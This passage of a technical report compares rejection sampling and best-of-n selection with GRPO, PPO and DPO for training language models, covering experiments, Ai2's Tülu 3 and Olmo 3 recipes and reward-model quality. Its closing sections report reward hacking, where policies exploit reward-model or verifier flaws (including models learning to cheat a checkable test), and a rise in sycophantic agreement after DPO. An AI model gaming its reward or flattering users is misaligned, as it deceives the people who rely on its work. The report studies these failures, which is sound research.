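Chaudhry then ran three rounds of rejection sampling on the sometimes-solved problems, drawing new samples from the latest model in the second and third. This raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The share was about the same for sampled accuracy, at 7.3 of 25.1 points.

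The 3.2 points are an uncertain estimate of the value of fresh samples. The three-round version also trained on more answers and for more steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points combine the effects of several differences: GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared answers within each group, refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and, on this set of problems, drew more samples.

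GRPO's answers were longer and more often reached the 4,352-token limit, and answers cut off there were counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from rejection sampling had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points. On a separate set of larger problems, too many answers were cut off to draw a conclusion.

The main limits are the narrow task and small scale. Chaudhry used one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Each setup was run three times, but all the single-draw runs shared the same samples, so their results probably vary less than they would with separately drawn samples.

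### Why kept answers come mostly from easy problems

A filter that keeps every correct answer gives each problem training examples in proportion to how often the model already solves it. In the mixed set of 100 problems, the model solved the 34 hard ones in about 9% of its attempts and the other 66 in about 58%, so only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers (7.5%) came from hard problems. Five of the 100 problems had no correct answer in 192 attempts and contributed no training examples.

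GRPO counteracts this through its weighting of answers. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of two problems, and solves the first once and the second seven times. Rejection sampling keeps one answer from the first problem and seven from the second. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives the one correct answer to the first problem a weight of about 2.5 and each correct answer to the second a weight of about 0.35. The total weight on correct answers is then the same for both problems.

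A developer can also balance the data before training. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, give harder problems more samples. If pᵢ is the share of correct answers to problem i and Gᵢ the average size of the training gradient from a correct answer, their rule is roughly

number of samples for problem i ∝ Gᵢ / √pᵢ

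The full formula also reduces the number of samples for problems that the model almost never solves, since extra attempts there would be mostly wasted. Suppose 20 samples are split between two problems with equal gradients, one that the model solves 90% of the time and one that it solves 10% of the time. Equal sampling gives each problem 10 samples and yields about nine correct answers to the easy problem and one to the hard one. The rule gives 5 samples to the easy problem and 15 to the hard one, which yields about 4.5 and 1.5 correct answers, so the hard problem's share of correct answers rises from 10% to 25%.

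On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method raised the average score of RAFT++ from 36.4 to 39.6, above ordinary GRPO's 38.1, but it also raised GRPO's score to 40.4. It cut the number of updates needed to a half or a quarter, not counting the extra answers it samples to estimate difficulty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it hardly changed the final score of RAFT++.

The bias toward easy problems probably explains only part of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment. GRPO still led by 8.4 points when both methods trained only on easy problems, which varied little in difficulty. Training only on problems that the model sometimes solved did not help rejection sampling, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of GRPO's advantage. That selection removed the easiest and the impossible problems, but the rest still supplied answers in proportion to how often the model solved them. Chaudhry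 did not test a limit on the number of answers per problem, which would have balanced the data more directly.

### How the results fit together

The results are easier to reconcile alongside how many times each developer drew fresh samples. The rows use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | New samples for the method that trains on winners | Its score | Reinforcement learning |
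|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, 4 samples | Throughout | 59.5 | 61.9 (RLOO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | Every iteration | 56.1 | 56.3 (GRPO) |
| Yao and colleagues, 7B | Throughout | 49.1 | 49.1 (GRPO) |
| Yao and colleagues, 1.5B | Throughout | 36.4 | 38.1 (GRPO) |
| Carrino and colleagues, 1.5B | Throughout | 36.0 | 37.3 (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry, sometimes-solved problems | Three rounds | 70.1 | 77.8 (GRPO) |
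| Chaudhry, sometimes-solved problems | Single draw | 66.9 | 77.8 (GRPO) |

With constant resampling, discarding the losing answers lowered scores by 0 to about 2.4 points, except on the 0.5-billion-parameter model that collapsed. The method fell almost 11 points behind when answers were sampled only once. Using stale samples therefore seems to do more harm than discarding answers.

The experiments differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems, so their model rarely trained on the same one twice, while Chaudhry had at most 100. There, GRPO returned to each problem many times with new answers, while rejection sampling repeated the same stored answers for four or eight passes. A single round of sampling over hundreds of thousands of problems, as in DeepSeek-R1, may therefore lose much less than it did in Chaudhry's experiments.

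The studies also used different baselines. In the 2025 near-ties with GRPO, the baseline was RAFT++, which uses PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Chaudhry used the plain supervised loss, as most developers do when they build a dataset by rejection sampling. In Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter test, plain RAFT scored 4 points below GRPO even with fresh samples.

Chaudhry regards the two sets of results as compatible because none of the 2026 runs refreshed its samples at every step. A run that did would be the most informative addition. If it closed most of the remaining 7.7-point gap, the gap would be mainly due to stale samples. If it didn't, discarding the wrong answers would be the likelier explanation.

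Some evidence suggests that discarded answers are worth using. Chaudhry reports that Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained some models only by reinforcing correct answers and others only by penalizing wrong ones. Reinforcing correct answers improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. This reduction is consistent with the fall in entropy that Xiong and colleagues saw when they trained only on correct answers. Penalizing wrong answers alone often matched GRPO.

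### With a reward model instead of a verifier

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, and some of it does not apply to chat.

Keeping every answer that passes a verifier or reaches a minimum reward-model score biases the training data toward easy prompts. Best-of-n avoids this bias because it keeps one answer for every prompt.

With a reward model, GRPO also no longer ignores prompts whose answers are all equally good or bad, because two different answers almost never get exactly the same score. Four equally bad answers might score −2.00, −2.01, −2.02 and −2.03. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify these tiny differences, and GRPO would train on mostly noise. Getting the benefit that Xiong and colleagues found in dropping prompts with only wrong answers would then require an explicit rule, such as a minimum score or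 a minimum gap between scores.

Filtering with a verifier discards wrong answers, while best-of-n with a reward model also discards the second-best answer, which may be nearly as good as the one kept. A model can learn more from such answers, but a training method that makes every answer with a below-average score less likely can also penalize good ones when the scores are inaccurate.

Fresh samples are also riskier when a reward model scores them, because a reward model, unlike a verifier, is less reliable on new kinds of answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples still raised the true reward in their artificial tasks. But in NVIDIA's test, which used a reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs, online training did worse than offline DPO.

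Ahmadian and colleagues ran the most direct test of RAFT against reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. They added random noise to the scores but did not study systematic errors that a policy can exploit, and they used GPT-4 in place of human judges. None of the controlled comparisons between RAFT and RLOO or GRPO used a model with more than 7 billion parameters. A fuller test for chatbots would compare training on only the winning answers with training on all answers, try each with stored and with fresh samples, use at least 16 answers per prompt, and have people judge the final results.

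## Is the reward model good enough to choose?

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried rejection sampling for Tülu 3, its family of open chatbots, but left it out of the final recipe, partly because publicly available judges often failed to pick the best answer. All the methods in this report rely on some kind of judge, but they don't all need the same things from it.

### Why Tülu 3 dropped rejection sampling

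Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) list rejection sampling in *Tülu 3* among the methods that did not work out. They trained a first model on their supervised and preference data and had it write n new answers to every supervised prompt. A reward model or a language-model judge ranked these answers together with the original from the dataset. The best became the new supervised example, and the rest could supply preference pairs. They planned to rerun the whole pipeline on the new data until performance stopped improving.

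Lambert and colleagues found that rejection sampling brought minimal gains for the compute it required, though they published no scores. They concluded that a strong judge is vital. They also found that keeping the original answer as a candidate worked much better than choosing only among the new ones. This suggests that the model's own answers were often worse than those already in the dataset, a problem no judge could have fixed.

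Meta and NVIDIA were better placed to choose responses because both had trained their own reward models. Even so, Meta's two quality scores for Llama 3 often disagreed, and NVIDIA replaced its first judge because it did poorly on pairs of responses that were hard to compare.

Ai2 also got poor results from online DPO with a reward model as the judge. The team trained the reward model on about 82,000 public comparisons and then on its own mathematics pairs. After 200,000 training episodes on mathematics problems, the policy had improved little or not at all on GSM8K and had become worse on MATH. Changing the temperature and the KL penalty did not help.

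Ai2's final recipe has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which here means PPO with a program checking the answers instead of a learned reward model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO contributed most of the improvement after supervised fine-tuning. At 405 billion parameters, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered MATH from 63.4 to 59.9. Then 75 steps of RLVR on mathematics problems raised MATH to 67.3.

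### Olmo 3: avoiding close decisions

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Ai2's next major recipe, which keeps the three stages. Ai2 filters sampled answers for the supervised data, but the answers come from other models, and programs do much of the checking. For one set of programming problems, Ai2 sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

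For DPO, Ai2 found a way to build pairs without a judge, known as delta learning. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, writes the rejected one. The large model is so much better that nobody needs to compare the two answers. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO on these pairs raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 64.5. Ai2 suspects that those answers were weaker than the data the model had already learned from, so imitating them made it worse, while the contrast with a much worse answer was still informative.

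Ai2 also tried to improve its older method, in which a GPT model judges answers from many models. The averages below cover nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

| Preference data for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous recipe | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answer-writing models | 55.4 |
| Same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
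| Same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

The newer judge brought no gain by itself. According to Ai2, this was because nearly all the answer-writing models had become good, so the chosen and rejected answers barely differed. Performance improved when Ai2 made the rejected answers worse. This also simplified judging, because spotting a clearly bad answer is easier than finding the best of several good ones, as rejection sampling had required in Tülu 3.

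Choosing preference pairs without a judge can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The rate was higher after training on delta-learning pairs alone than on GPT-judged pairs alone. A likely reason is that delta learning favors everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one, including the large model's flaws. Both kinds of pair also favored long answers, so Ai2 removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

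In the last stage, Ai2 reintroduced a learned judge into reinforcement learning. Programs check mathematics, code and precise instructions, while Qwen3 32B grades general chat from 0 to 1. Training on precise instructions alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and adding the other tasks largely prevented that drop. The mixed run received less reward in each domain than runs on that domain alone, yet did at least as well on the benchmarks, which Ai2 takes as a sign of less over-optimization. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 chat model, this stage still lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 69.7 to 59.8, while raising AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 57.9.

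### A larger reward model for selection and for PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which preceded Tülu 3, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of Washington tested how much a better reward model helps. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and first compared DPO with PPO on the same preference pairs from five datasets.

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points over 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO also used fresh samples, so these results compare two complete methods. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

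They then varied the reward model's size and trained it on either UltraFeedback (a set of AI-judged comparisons) or a mix of several datasets. They used each reward model both to pick the best of 16 answers from the supervised model and to train that model with PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
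| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback data, moving to the larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16. PPO's gain over the supervised model's average of 56.8 grew only from 5.4 to 6.0 points, and most of that increase came from GSM8K. The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different benchmarks, and PPO's includes factual questions that preference training hardly affects, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Still, the larger reward model clearly improved PPO's policy only slightly.

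A model fine-tuned on the best-of-16 answers would probably keep only part of the gain, as in the RAFT experiments. This study did not measure how much of the larger reward model's advantage would remain after fine-tuning.

PPO gained more from the 70-billion-parameter reward models when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best run raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, probably because it had not learned to score them.

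### RewardBench 2: the best selector can be a poor trainer

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The top model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, so choosing well was still hard for public reward models in 2025.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers written by the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. Benchmark accuracy predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models.

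| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tülu, made poor on purpose | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tülu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the benchmarks in the last column.

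Among the nine matching reward models, accuracy made little difference to PPO's results. PPO produced a policy that scored 60.2 with the least accurate reward model and 59.8 with the most accurate. All nine policies scored about the same as Tülu 3's own DPO model, which scored 60.3. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at choosing among the policy's answers, but PPO against them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points.

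Both tests began with the same policy, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently judge its original answers. They most likely became less reliable as PPO changed those answers, but the results don't prove this, and three reward models from one family are a small sample. Even a small difference in origin was enough, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in post-training. Meta built its Llama 2 reward models from its own chat models, which may have helped its PPO stage.

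A developer can therefore use a leaderboard to choose a reward model for best-of-n, but not for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise copying a top reward model's training recipe and applying it to one's own policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### How a judge's errors reach the policy

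If the judge's errors are random, they only make selection less effective. Suppose true quality and the judge's scores follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The answer the judge scores highest out of 16 is then, on average, 1.77ρ standard deviations better than a typical one. Doubling the correlation doubles this gain, which fits the strong link between the judge's accuracy and best-of-16 results.

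The gain also shrinks as the chatbot improves, because its answers differ less in quality and the best ones are harder to pick out. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the test could no longer separate good reward models from bad ones, and they went back to a weaker policy.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Length bias is a familiar example, and RLHFlow had to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that makes the reward model score it one point too high, and all other answers score the same. Best-of-16 would return an answer with the trick on only 0.16% of prompts, because the policy rarely writes one. The optimal policy for PPO's objective with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 69% of its answers would contain it. PPO would have to sample the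 trick first, but even at the original rate it would appear about 20 times in a run of 200,000 answers.

Fine-tuning on the selected answers weakens this protection, because the limit on selection applies only within a single round. If each round reproduced best-of-16 perfectly and the reward model stayed the same, the share of answers with the trick would be 0.16% after the first round, 2.5% after the second, 34% after the third and almost 100% after the fourth. Real training imitates the selected answers less exactly, and developers can correct the reward model between rounds.

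Selection is also unsafe if the error is common from the start. If one answer in ten contained the trick, best-of-16 would return it 81% of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that methods cannot be ranked by vulnerability using only their distance from the original policy. A large change may lead to answers that the judge scores accurately, while a small one may concentrate on a nearby mistake.

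### Reward hacking under selection and reinforcement learning

The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human judgments, the OpenAI researchers let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n or PPO and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

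best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (this β is not the KL coefficient). Under both formulas, true quality first rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. PPO had to move much further from the original policy to gain or lose the same amount.

This supports only part of the case against reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal distance from the starting model, the curves looked much alike. PPO was behind at first but reached a higher peak in true quality, so it was not simply more vulnerable to the reward model's errors. If stopped in time, it gained more from the same reward model. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off between distance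 and true quality.

The experiment is a limited guide to the recipes. Its PPO runs mostly used default settings, and its best-of-n runs did not train on the highest-scoring samples. Gao and colleagues also took best-of-n to 1,000 samples, and to 60,000 in one test, whereas Meta drew 10 to 30 for Llama 3. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw at the largest sample counts is therefore weak evidence about a single round of a recipe like Meta's.

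DPO is also prone to overoptimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for PPO also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Olmo 3's DPO runs show the same rise and fall. AlpacaEval scores improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, after which more data did not help or lowered them.

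A September 2026 study connects these limits to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that

gain in true quality ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further brings no more true gain and risks reward hacking. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds only about 12%.

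The formula fitted both best-of-n and policy tilting, which shifts probability toward high-scoring answers, but Aouad and colleagues did not test PPO. They also assume that the developer picks the pairs to compare without knowing anything about the answers' true quality. New comparisons of the latest policy's best answers, as in Llama 2, fall outside that assumption and might do better.

Other work confirms that selection alone can go wrong. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this in robot control, where choosing less strictly by score helped modestly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and proposes more pessimistic scoring.

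Verifiers have gaps too, and fine-tuning can make a model more likely to exploit them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models with GRPO on a check that the models could cheat, and used a stricter one for measurement. Most off-the-shelf models cheated little and still benefited from the training. After fine-tuning on another model's answers, many learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B did not. In the models that cheated, supervised fine-tuning had introduced the behavior and reinforcement learning made it common. A recipe that filters samples with a flawed check and then runs reinforcement learning against the same check could cause the same problem.
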